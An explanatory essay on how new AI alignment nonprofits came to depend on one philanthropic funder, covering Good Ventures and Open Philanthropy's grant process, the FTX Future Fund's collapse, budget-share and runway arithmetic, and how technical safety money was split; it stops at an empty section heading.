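# How new AI alignment groups came to depend on one philanthropic funder

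## How a new alignment group gets its money, and what dependence on one funder means

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The broader term "AI safety" also covers testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and training new researchers. Many people who do this work are employed by AI companies or universities. Others work at small independent nonprofits funded mostly by grants. Most of the philanthropic money for alignment research has come from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation on the advice of a separate organisation.

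### The donors, their foundation and its adviser

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then Asana, which makes software for managing work, and Tuna was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. They write in *Our Story* that they founded Good Ventures in 2011 and that it has since distributed more than $5 billion, on problems ranging from malaria to powerful AI.

Good Ventures has no full-time staff, which is unusual for a foundation of its size, and accepts no unsolicited requests for money. It relies on two outside organisations to find its grants: GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities in global health, and Open Philanthropy, which covers a wider range of causes, including AI. In 2023 Good Ventures paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, which included GiveWell's picks, and about $4 million on other interests of its own.

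Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Formally, the adviser recommends and the foundation decides, but in practice the two are close. For most of its history the adviser worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", as Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) puts it. The donors also help to govern the organisation that advises them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the boards of both the company that employs the grantmaking staff and the nonprofit that employs the researchers, and Moskovitz sits on both.

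The adviser stayed separate because it wanted to serve other donors too. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that those donors supplied about 15% of the money the adviser raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied more than $200 million out of more than $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Both figures cover all causes, so they don't show how much of the AI money comes from other donors.

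When Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy disagree, Good Ventures decides how its own money is spent. When it left some grant areas in June 2024, it said the decision had been made by the foundation "and not by the staff of Open Philanthropy." A group applying for Good Ventures money therefore needs both an adviser that likes its work and a foundation willing to fund work of that kind.

### One grant, from first contact to renewal

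A new group that needs, say, $125,000 a month for salaries and computing cannot ask Good Ventures for the money directly. It has to go through Good Ventures' adviser, Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff identify most grantees themselves. The other route is an open call, a public invitation to apply.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which the adviser ran under its old name, was a call for technical AI safety research. Applicants first sent a 300-word statement and could expect an answer within two weeks. Those who passed that step sent a full proposal with a budget and waited roughly two months more. Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million. The call listed 21 preferred research areas and warned of a high bar for a few of them, including wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It also set a higher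 bar for founding a new organisation than for other types of grant. A new group could therefore be rejected at the first step because of its topic, or face a stricter test later because it was new. Coefficient Giving has since sought founders more actively through *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives that was open in September 2026.

If the group gets a hearing, a programme officer (who handles grants in one field) talks to the founders and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues don't share the officer's interest, the process ends there, before the group has spent much time on it. Staff sometimes skip the note when the group has come through an open call. The investigation that follows typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Among other things, the officer asks what the group would do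 with grants of different sizes. Coefficient Giving allows four to six months for complex or multi-year grants.

The officer who still favours the grant then makes the case to a manager and senior leadership, who decide within a week or two. The donors used to be much more involved in this step. In 2016, Open Philanthropy described a process in which both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, had to sign off on each grant. By March 2017 it had loosened the rule so that Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and agree with at least half of an officer's grantmaking, and up to a tenth could go through with only basic checks. One officer's judgment can therefore count for a lot, and a new group may have only one officer to convince.

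After this conditional approval, the adviser formally recommends the grant to whichever body holds the money. That may be Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor or adviser proposes gifts. The body does the legal checks and pays the grant. The obstacles at this stage are mostly paperwork. The group must be a legal entity with a bank account in its own name, although Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* suggests that new groups consider a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money on their behalf. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for US nonprofits and 40 days for nonprofits abroad. Universities waited longer, with a median of 76 days for those outside the United States.

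More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants are paid, and most of the exceptions are cases where the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Good Ventures' approval of a single grant at the last stage is more or less a formality, but by then the staff have had months to drop whatever the foundation would not pay for. The foundation exercises its power earlier, by deciding which kinds of work the staff can recommend at all.

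The adviser can also close a funding area while applicants wait for decisions. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving began to wind down its Forecasting Fund while it was still reviewing applications to one of the fund's *Requests for Proposals*, on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. Staff continued to evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer than they had announced.

When a grant eligible for renewal nears its end date, the officer opens a new investigation, which looks mainly at progress since the last one and can go faster. The group has no claim to more money until that investigation succeeds, even if the first grant went well.

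### Why a new group has few other sources

An alignment nonprofit can't sell shares in itself as a young company can, and it usually has little to sell as a product because it publishes most of what it finds. Coefficient Giving (2025) explains why the market underfunds this work. The rewards for making AI more capable come quickly and go to the companies that do it, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people. Companies do pay for some safety work, but a nonprofit whose research mostly benefits people other than its buyers will find few customers.

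A new alignment group also has no savings, so it has to pay its first salaries from its first grant, whereas a university can fund a research team for a year from its endowment. Salaries are high because AI companies compete for the same people. When Coefficient Giving recruited its own grantmakers, it had to compete with safety jobs at large AI companies that could pay millions of dollars a year. A new group also has to pay for commercial AI models and rented computers for its experiments.

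Then there is the missing track record. MATS, now a large training programme for alignment researchers, was a side project of some Stanford-affiliated students when Open Philanthropy made its first grant of $250,000 to it in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and there were no permanent full-time staff. A funder that insisted on past results would have turned it down. Open Philanthropy had explained in 2016 that none of its criteria required a strong track record, and this willingness to bet early is a large part of why new groups ended up with this funder and not another. (MATS is the funder's own pick of its successes, so it cannot show how often such bets pay off.)

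There are other sources of money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and directed over $60 million in 2025, and a fund that grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. A $200,000 grant would keep the group in the example going for about seven weeks. Schmidt Sciences offered larger grants in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*: up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to over $5 million in the other, for projects of one to three years. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that an industry-backed fund chose its projects from more than 100 proposals. Much of this money pays for a defined piece of research rather than for the general upkeep of an organisation. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which announced a fund for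 early-stage work in 2026, argues that this niche "needs many more funders". The people behind the fund have an interest in that being true, but the sizes and terms of the other grants also suggest it.

### Kinds of grant

Two groups with the same income from the same funder can be in very different positions, depending on the terms.

General support funds the organisation as a whole, so the group can spend it on rent, move it from a failing project to a promising one, or save some for a bad year. A project grant pays only for the work in the agreement. When the project ends or its end date arrives, the group must return any money it has not spent or committed, unless the funder grants an extension. Coefficient Giving also typically limits indirect expenses, which are overheads not tied to a single project, to 15% of direct costs for organisations other than universities. Under that limit,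 a project with $1 million of direct costs brings in at most $150,000 towards rent, accounting and the search for other donors. A group that relies on project grants can therefore have all its work funded and still have almost no reserve.

Multi-year grants let a group wait longer before it has to seek renewal. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. That is about $9.6 million a year, and for those three years the group can sign leases and offer proper contracts. But a group that has grown to fit a grant of that size needs a similar one when it ends, and few funders could provide it.

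An exit grant is a last grant that gives a group time to replace a funder who is leaving. In an early example from outside AI, Open Philanthropy had recommended $300,000 over two years to Future of Research, a group working to improve how science is run. It followed this with a final $150,000, enough for one more year at the same rate, to support the group "while it looks for other sources of funding." Open Philanthropy was leaving because it had given less attention to science policy than it had planned and felt unable to evaluate the group's work properly, not because the group had done anything wrong.

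A funder can also limit dependence from the start. Open Philanthropy sometimes paid only part of a request in the hope that others would join, which leaves the group short if they don't. It went further with GiveWell, where it and Good Ventures cap their support at 20% of operating expenses. GiveWell has many other donors to make up the rest, but a month-old alignment group under the same cap would be missing four-fifths of its budget.

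### Budget share, field share and runway

"Dependence on one funder" can mean two things, and people often switch between them when arguing about it. *Budget share* is the fraction of a group's yearly income that comes from its largest funder. *Field share* is the fraction of all philanthropic funding for AI safety that comes from one funder.

A funder can provide a small share of a field's money and still provide most of every new group's budget. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, with $90 million going to one large institute and $1 million to each of ten new groups. A funder that gives $900,000 to each new group and nothing to the institute has a field share of 9%, but its budget share in every new group is 90%. If it leaves, the field's total falls by only 9%, while all ten new groups are in trouble. If the funder instead gives $45 million to the institute and nothing to the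 new groups, its field share is 45%, but the new groups would lose no funding if it left.

The two measures are linked by an average. If grants are the groups' only income, and *b* stands for each group's yearly income and *s* for the part of it that this funder supplies, then

field share = (b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …) ÷ (b₁ + b₂ + …).

Big budgets dominate that sum, so field share is a poor guide to the position of small new groups.

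Measuring one funder's share of a group's budget takes some care. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That suggests a very high share, but the exact figure depends on how many years the grant covers and what other income the group has. The US tax test of how much of a charity's support comes from the public doesn't settle the question either, because it excludes grants from Good Ventures but counts grants from Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds as public support. A group could therefore pass comfortably even if Coefficient Giving advised on all of its funding.

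*Runway* is the number of months a group can operate on the money it holds. With $1.5 million in the bank and costs of $125,000 a month, the group in the example has 12 months. Restrictions on how it can spend the money can shorten that. Suppose $500,000 is reserved for a project that costs $25,000 a month and ends in ten months. The other $1 million has to cover the remaining $100,000 of monthly costs, so it runs out in month ten. By then the group has spent only $250,000 of the project money and has to return the rest.

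A group's runway and its main funder's share of its budget determine how long it can survive losing that funder. If the group's income had matched its spending and its other donors keep giving, it can last for its runway divided by that share. A group with 12 months of runway would last 12 months if the main funder's share was 100%, 15 months if it was 80% and 30 months if it was 40%.

A group has to find a replacement funder within those months. Coefficient Giving's usual times for investigation, approval and payment add up to roughly two to four months for an ordinary grant to a US nonprofit, and five to seven for a complex or multi-year one. Suppose the group with 12 months of runway and a single funder spends four months on a renewal that fails, then another seven seeking a large grant from a new funder that works at the same pace. If the new funder agrees, the money arrives with one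 month of runway left. The staff can see this risk too, and may start looking for other jobs well before then.

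## Up to 2022: one large funder, then FTX

In 2015, when hardly anyone funded AI safety, Elon Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell. In 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated worldwide spending on AI safety at about $9 million a year. In a field that small, a foundation with billions could become the largest funder without making AI a large part of its giving.

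### Open Philanthropy's early grants

In the interview *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was giving away between $100 million and $200 million a year. AI was one of its four main areas, alongside criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and pandemics. He said that his staff often looked for projects no other funder was in a position to support. A funder that picks neglected projects will often be their only funder, so some of the later dependence followed from this method, whether or not Open Philanthropy wanted it.

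Spending on AI safety grew quickly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated from Open Philanthropy's grants database that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. In 2022 Open Philanthropy alone spent about $73 million. That was only about a ninth of the grants it recommended across all causes that year, which Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* puts at more than $650 million. Single-year totals can mislead because the database records the whole of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. An $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, counts towards 2021 although it covered five years.

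Other early recipients were OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups. By 2022, recipients also included younger organisations such as Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety. The median AI safety grant was $265,000 and the average was $1.7 million, so a few large grants made up much of the total.

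### How much of a budget should one donor cover?

GiveWell had faced this question early, because it was in danger of depending on Good Ventures. GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) gives two reasons for limiting how much of its budget the foundation provided. If GiveWell and Good Ventures fell out, GiveWell would have to shrink abruptly, and fear of that would make it hard to stay independent in the meantime. GiveWell also wanted to serve many donors, and thought it would neglect them if one donor paid for everything.

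GiveWell's solution was to work out what its budget would be if it had no relationship with Good Ventures, and to raise about 80% of that amount elsewhere. Good Ventures could pay in full for extra work it wanted, preferably temporary research by consultants, since GiveWell could stop that work without losing its core staff. A reader suggested that Good Ventures instead guarantee payments for some years after the relationship ended. GiveWell replied that this would partly solve the first problem but not the second, and would cost Good Ventures much more.

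GiveWell soon loosened the limit. *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) kept a 20% cap on Good Ventures' share of the costs of recommending charities, but let it cover up to 50% of the costs of the Open Philanthropy Project, which by then made up about half of GiveWell's expenses. This raised the overall ceiling from 20% to about 35%. People also disagreed about applying such reasoning to the charities GiveWell recommended. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman argued that any threat a single funder posed to these charities' independence should be judged case by case.

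Open Philanthropy never had a firm cap on how much of its own grantees' budgets it would supply. Karnofsky said in a later interview that half was only ever the point at which it got nervous, though many people believed it was a strict limit. Open Philanthropy already provided more than half the budget of many organisations in effective altruism, and sometimes 95%. He disliked this, because a group that depends so heavily on one funder worries that it will lose everything if it annoys that funder.

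Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes calculated a "fair share". They estimated how much money all sympathetic donors might have available for an organisation, and covered a share of its budget equal to Open Philanthropy's share of that money, often about two thirds. A group that needed $3 million would get $2 million and have to find the rest. This stops other donors from leaving Open Philanthropy to pay for everything, but it doesn't do much to limit dependence, because the funder's share of each budget rises with its share of the available money. A new group also has to find the other donors and persuade them that they owe a share.

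In August 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 "despite strong reservations" about its research, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. The staff doubted MIRI's research approach, had trouble judging the technical quality of the research, and worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement when they had made few other grants in the field.

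Fourteen months later they recommended $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to one outside machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so a large one would stand out less. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's yearly budget with $1.25 million a year, which implies a total of roughly $2.5 million.

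MIRI received further grants before the three years were up. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists $2,652,500 over two years. If MIRI spent both grants evenly, they provided about $2.6 million a year while they overlapped. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750, based on the combined judgments of a committee. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750, so another donor presumably supplied the remaining $1.46 million.

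These four grants add up to about $14.6 million. MIRI received more than that in 2021 alone, when an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave it $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it $4 million. MIRI could attract such gifts partly because it had been raising money from individuals for years. Few younger groups had a similar following among donors, and Open Philanthropy was not yet putting much effort into finding other donors for them. Karnofsky (2018) called this a long-term aim but not a major priority, because the staff first wanted to improve their own grantmaking.

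### The FTX Future Fund

A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022. Its main source of money was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the 2017 MIRI grant for Open Philanthropy, so although the fund's money came from a different source, its judgment was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy's.

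The Future Fund worked much faster than Open Philanthropy. Its first open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which it funded 69, or about 4%. It also gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to award as they saw fit. Staff checked these "regrants" mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, typically within 72 hours, while an ordinary Open Philanthropy grant took months. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all causes. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million. More than half of the AI money went out as regrants, which averaged about $180,000 each, a size that suited individuals and very small teams.

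By August the total for AI had reached about $32 million. That figure counts the grants in the fund's public database, and some of the money may never have arrived. (Bankman-Fried and colleagues also led a $580 million investment round in the AI company Anthropic, but that was not a grant.)

FTX's new fund considerably reduced Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding. In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million to AI safety, and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million. Open Philanthropy provided about 62% of the money from these funders, compared with the roughly 86% it would have provided without FTX. Its true share was slightly higher in both cases because it also supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income.

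The field now had two large funders, and some groups received grants from both. AI Impacts, which studies when AI might reach various abilities, received $365,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $250,000 from the FTX Future Fund for a survey of researchers. If those grants had been its only income, Open Philanthropy would have provided 59% of it, compared with 100% without the Future Fund grant. But a group whose only grant came from FTX still depended entirely on one funder.

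Such a group also could not count on a second grant. The regranting programme was a trial due to end around October, and the fund had no plans for another open call in the next couple of months. Still, many people expected the money to keep coming. In *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, Lewars (2022) recalls forecasts that FTX would make 28% to 40% of all "longtermist" grants in 2022. Longtermist work aims to improve the distant future, and for these funders it included AI safety, pandemic prevention and building up effective altruism.

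### November 2022

FTX's leaders had misused customers' deposits. The company ran out of money in early November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund closed.

Groups that had been promised grants but not yet paid lost the money at once. Those that had already been paid risked having to return the money. Under US bankruptcy law, whoever takes charge of a failed company can try to recover some of its earlier payments, including gifts, and share the money among creditors. Recipients had to return many of the grants paid after 11 August. Even a group that expected to win a legal dispute might be afraid to spend its grant until the question was settled. For example, a group that held $600,000, including $400,000 from FTX, and spent $50,000 a month would have four months of runway instead of 12 if it set the FTX money aside.

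The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, said it would voluntarily return its $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Open Philanthropy's database shows a grant to the centre for the same amount in the same month, which suggests that Open Philanthropy replaced the money. If so, the centre avoided a large loss, but a bigger share of its income now came from Open Philanthropy.

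The Future Fund had granted an even larger amount, $5 million, to Ought, a nonprofit that was building a research assistant called Elicit on top of language models. That was almost a sixth of everything the fund gave to AI. In early 2023 Tallinn's fund supported Ought and other groups, giving about $13 million to AI safety in that one round, nearly twice its total for 2022. The increase was useful, but much smaller than the $32 million that the Future Fund had granted between February and August 2022.

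Most groups looked to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2022), in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, wrote that it had no investments in FTX, but its available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. Its spending was rising, and it would now receive requests from FTX's former grantees as well. It therefore paused most new longtermist commitments for what he hoped would be about a month, which could delay applications even from groups that FTX had never funded. It kept its existing commitments, and staff could still make urgent grants or prevent serious disruption at core grantees.

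In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader argued that Open Philanthropy should spend more for a year, because FTX's grantees had already passed a review and started work, and letting them collapse would discourage future founders. James Ozden replied that FTX had approved these projects when money was plentiful, so many might not deserve support now that it was scarce. He preferred grants of about three months to help people move on. Both arguments had merit, but Ozden's option was more realistic because Open Philanthropy's own assets had shrunk.

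In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, posted on 16 November, Open Philanthropy invited funding requests from groups in its longtermist areas that had never received their FTX money, or that wanted to set aside FTX money for creditors. It also offered to forward applications, with the applicants' permission, to donors who could give at least $100,000. The EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* lists another emergency fund, which an organisation called Nonlinear announced three days before Open Philanthropy's call.

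According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for longtermist grants when it ended its pause, after ranking past grants against one another to find a new cut-off. Longterm Wiki also records that Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by half before they recovered. Even so, Open Philanthropy kept its promises to grantees and resumed giving. Part of its donors' wealth was already in foundations, where it was committed to charity, while FTX's giving had depended much more directly on the survival of one business.

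### Was two ever enough?

Lewars, who ran a charity that recruits donors, wrote days after FTX's collapse that about 85% of effective altruism's expected funding had come from two sources, whose value depended on two or three volatile assets. He wanted more donors of every size, including very rich ones. He thought that telling FTX's founders to sell their shares and diversify would not have worked, because a sale could have crashed the price and the demand might have put them off giving. He also thought that grants from a proper charitable foundation would have been safer from creditors.

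The argument continued in June 2024 in the comments under Open Philanthropy's notice that Good Ventures would leave some grant areas. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to build other funding channels, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He wrote that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the problem again once FTX was gone.

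Another commenter answered that treating FTX and Open Philanthropy as enough had been a mistake even at the time, though he had not foreseen how FTX would fail. He was right that two funders gave little protection, especially when most groups had only one of them. But the collapse doesn't show that the field would have been safer without FTX. Some groups spent their grants on useful work before November and never had to repay them. The groups hurt most were those that had hired people or signed leases counting on money they had not yet received. Moskovitz replied that he had never thought two funders were enough, but had seen FTX as a sign of "momentum" and expected more donors to follow, which he no longer believed by 2024.

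## 2023 to mid-2024: how much new groups relied on Open Philanthropy

After FTX collapsed, AI safety still had another large funder besides Open Philanthropy. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to the field in 2023, more than four times as much as in 2022. Stephen McAleese, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, also counts about $46 million from Open Philanthropy that year and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy therefore gave about 57% of the three funders' total, a little below its 62% in 2022, when FTX was still giving.

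But the money now came from fewer donors, with Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund together supplying about 95% of that total. New funds were opening, but not all of them brought new donors, so a group with grants from three funds could still depend on two donors. Tallinn was the main donor to Lightspeed Grants, which planned to give away $5 million in its first round, and Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023.

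### Open Philanthropy's share of the field

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024), Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had just helped choose grants for Tallinn's fund. His estimate excludes government and industry money, and McAleese's count for 2024 suggests that it was cautious.

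McAleese added up the grants that the main funders had published and estimated the rest. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of the $111.2 million total, or 57%. The total includes $10 million from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and about $12.9 million from grant programmes that AI companies backed. Without those, Open Philanthropy's share rises to 72%. Open Philanthropy also supplied part of the government money, contributing $5 million to the agency's $20 million programme for 2023 and 2024.

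Predictions of what other donors would give had been too high. A reader commenting on McAleese's overview projected that Open Philanthropy would give $80 million in 2024 out of $189 million in all, or only 42%. The projection included $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, which had received a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million in 2021. McAleese later estimated the institute's giving at $5 million, and the money it had not granted did not reduce Open Philanthropy's share of the field's funding.

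AI companies also pay their own safety researchers. McAleese estimated the size of the safety teams at four companies, multiplied by typical salaries, and doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. This came to about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). Adding it to the 2024 total would lower Open Philanthropy's share to 44%. The estimate dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees, so it was probably too low by 2024. But new nonprofits can't apply for this money, so Open Philanthropy's share of philanthropic funding is the relevant figure for them.

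A much higher figure, 89%, comes from a tally of 2023 funding for effective altruism as a whole. Open Philanthropy gave $691 million of the roughly $778 million total. Other donors gave about $87 million, including $33 million from Tallinn's fund and perhaps $15 million from individuals.

That figure covers all causes, including malaria and chicken welfare. AI safety made up less than 7% of the $691 million, so the 89% is weak evidence of how much alignment groups relied on Open Philanthropy. The figure also leaves out the $318 million that GiveWell raised, on the grounds that many of GiveWell's donors don't think of themselves as effective altruists. Including GiveWell's money raises the total to about $1,096 million and lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 63%.

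The 63% may be too low, because Open Philanthropy gives to GiveWell's recommended charities and some money may appear in both totals. If the overlap is *x* million dollars, the share is 691 ÷ (1,096 − *x*). Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, mentions two grants totalling $129 million for malaria and vitamin A programmes that GiveWell had recommended. If GiveWell's total included both, the share would be 71%. The share can therefore be anywhere from 63% to 89%, depending mostly on how one treats GiveWell. The figure used for Open Philanthropy matters much less. Using the $575 million that Good Ventures actually paid out that year lowers the 89% to 87%.

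Giving in these circles was still concentrated two years later. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* reports that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together moved about 80% of the money. Their combined share in the 2023 tally was about 92%, although the two counts may not cover the same organisations.

### Open Philanthropy's share of single budgets

Todd also wrote that groups able to receive Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation." Its share of the whole field's funding can be lower because some groups got nothing from it. For example, if Open Philanthropy supplies 72% of the field's philanthropic money and groups it doesn't fund receive 10%, the groups it does fund receive the other 90%. Its average share of their budgets, weighted by size, is then 72 ÷ 90, or 80%.

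Records for individual groups are less complete. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $1,535,480 in startup funding to Apollo Research, a new group that tests whether AI models are deceptive (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Tallinn's fund gave it $882,000 the same year. If Apollo had no other income, Open Philanthropy provided 64% of its money in 2023.

Apollo relied more on Open Philanthropy in 2024. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* lists $2,178,700 in May, while Tallinn's fund gave $250,000 in the round that Todd took part in. Open Philanthropy's share of those two grants was 90%. Including the 2023 grants, its share was 77%. Any income from other sources would lower these percentages.

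FAR.AI spent most of 2022 as a project inside an established charity and incorporated that October, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. Open Philanthropy gave it $460,000 in July 2023. Two larger grants followed in April 2024. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records $2,160,000 over three years for general support, and Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records $1,800,000 over two years for events and outreach.

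Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $1.6 million a year, or about 19% of the $8.6 million that Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc* lists as the group's spending in 2024. Its income that year was much higher, at $24.3 million, possibly because US nonprofits usually record a firm multi-year promise in full when they receive it. Counted in full, the two grants make up 16% of that income. The true share could be larger if the income included other grants from Open Philanthropy, or a little smaller because Good Ventures revised the amount of the general support grant in July 2025.

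FAR.AI's income exceeded its spending by $15.7 million in 2024. If it was free to spend all of that, the surplus could cover about 22 months of costs at that year's rate, which few new groups could match. It also charges companies for consulting, but contributions made up almost 96% of its income. A low share of funding from Open Philanthropy in one year may not last, though. Its three-year grant to FAR.AI in September 2025 is worth more per year than FAR.AI's total spending in 2024.

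Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI progress, are public, but the share of Epoch's funding they provided is unclear. Open Philanthropy gave it $6.9 million in April 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records a two-year renewal of $4,132,488 in February 2025. If the first grant had to last the 22 months until the second, it was worth about $3.8 million a year, compared with about $2.1 million for the second. Epoch would then have needed about $1.7 million a year from other sources to make up the difference.

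Open Philanthropy's support for MATS is harder to trace because some of it went through other organisations. In April 2023, for instance, Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture, an AI company, $245,000 for the programme.

| Group | Started | Income or spending | Open Philanthropy's known grants, 2023–24 | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Budget in the millions (2024) | $3.7 million | 77% of known grants from its two main funders |
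| FAR.AI | 2022 | Income $24.3 million, spending $8.6 million (2024) | $4.4 million, partly for later years | About 16% of 2024 income, from the two 2024 grants |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Unknown | $6.9 million | Unknown |
| MATS | 2021 | Unknown | At least $245,000 | Unknown |

Apollo's numbers fit Todd's 80% but FAR.AI's don't, and two groups are too few to confirm or reject that figure. Grant sizes help explain why high shares would be common. According to McAleese, the average AI safety grant was $1.67 million from Open Philanthropy and $274,000 from Tallinn's fund. For the group in the earlier example, which spends $125,000 a month, the average Open Philanthropy grant would last 13 months and the average grant from Tallinn's fund about two. Replacing one average Open Philanthropy grant would take about six from Tallinn's fund.

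### What the technical money paid for

A new alignment group also had to work on something Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. In October 2024 Thomas Barnes published *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, based on a few hours with the funder's grants database. He took the grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed those for policy, and sorted the rest by research topic, usually from the name of the grant alone.

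Barnes found $28 million in technical grants for 2024 up to that point. Of this, 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. That left about $9 million for everything else, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness, value alignment and training new researchers. Barnes projected that these other areas would receive $10.8 million over the full year, roughly what they would get if grants continued at the same pace. They received $43.4 million in 2023 and $62.1 million in 2022, so the projected fall over two years was 83%.

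Barnes worried that so much testing would give people an excellent understanding of when dangerous systems arrive without stopping anyone from building them. But companies and governments may accept costly safeguards more readily once a test has shown them what a model can do. Good tests can therefore lead to safer systems, but only if somebody else has developed the safeguards, which is the work many alignment groups do.

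The 83% figure probably overstates the fall. Open Philanthropy often published grants some time after approving them, so Barnes was comparing incomplete data for 2024 with two full years. Berger later put technical grants for all of 2024 at roughly $50 million, about half of it for benchmarks. That leaves about $25 million for other technical work, 60% less than Barnes's 2022 total.

His filter also missed alignment groups that Open Philanthropy funded under a different label. Both of FAR.AI's grants from April 2024 came from its "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" programme, so his count left out nearly $4 million for one technical group. A few large multi-year awards were also counted entirely in 2022, which could make the following years look worse than they were for the groups still spending that money.

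A bigger problem with the starting point is that Barnes's total for 2022 is about two and a half times Ajeya Cotra's estimate, presumably because Barnes counted nearly everything that wasn't policy. In *New roles on my team* (2023), Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended only about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022, and a similar amount in 2023 up to mid-October. Cotra ran these grants, so the estimate deserves some weight.

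Comparing Cotra's figure for 2022 with Berger's for 2024 suggests that technical funding doubled in two years while funding for work other than benchmarks stayed at about $25 million. Barnes's figures suggest that non-benchmark funding collapsed. I would not put much weight on either trend, since the categories differ.

On either set of figures, though, benchmarks received at least half of the technical funding in 2024, and groups working on other alignment problems saw no growth.

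### The open calls of 2023 and 2024

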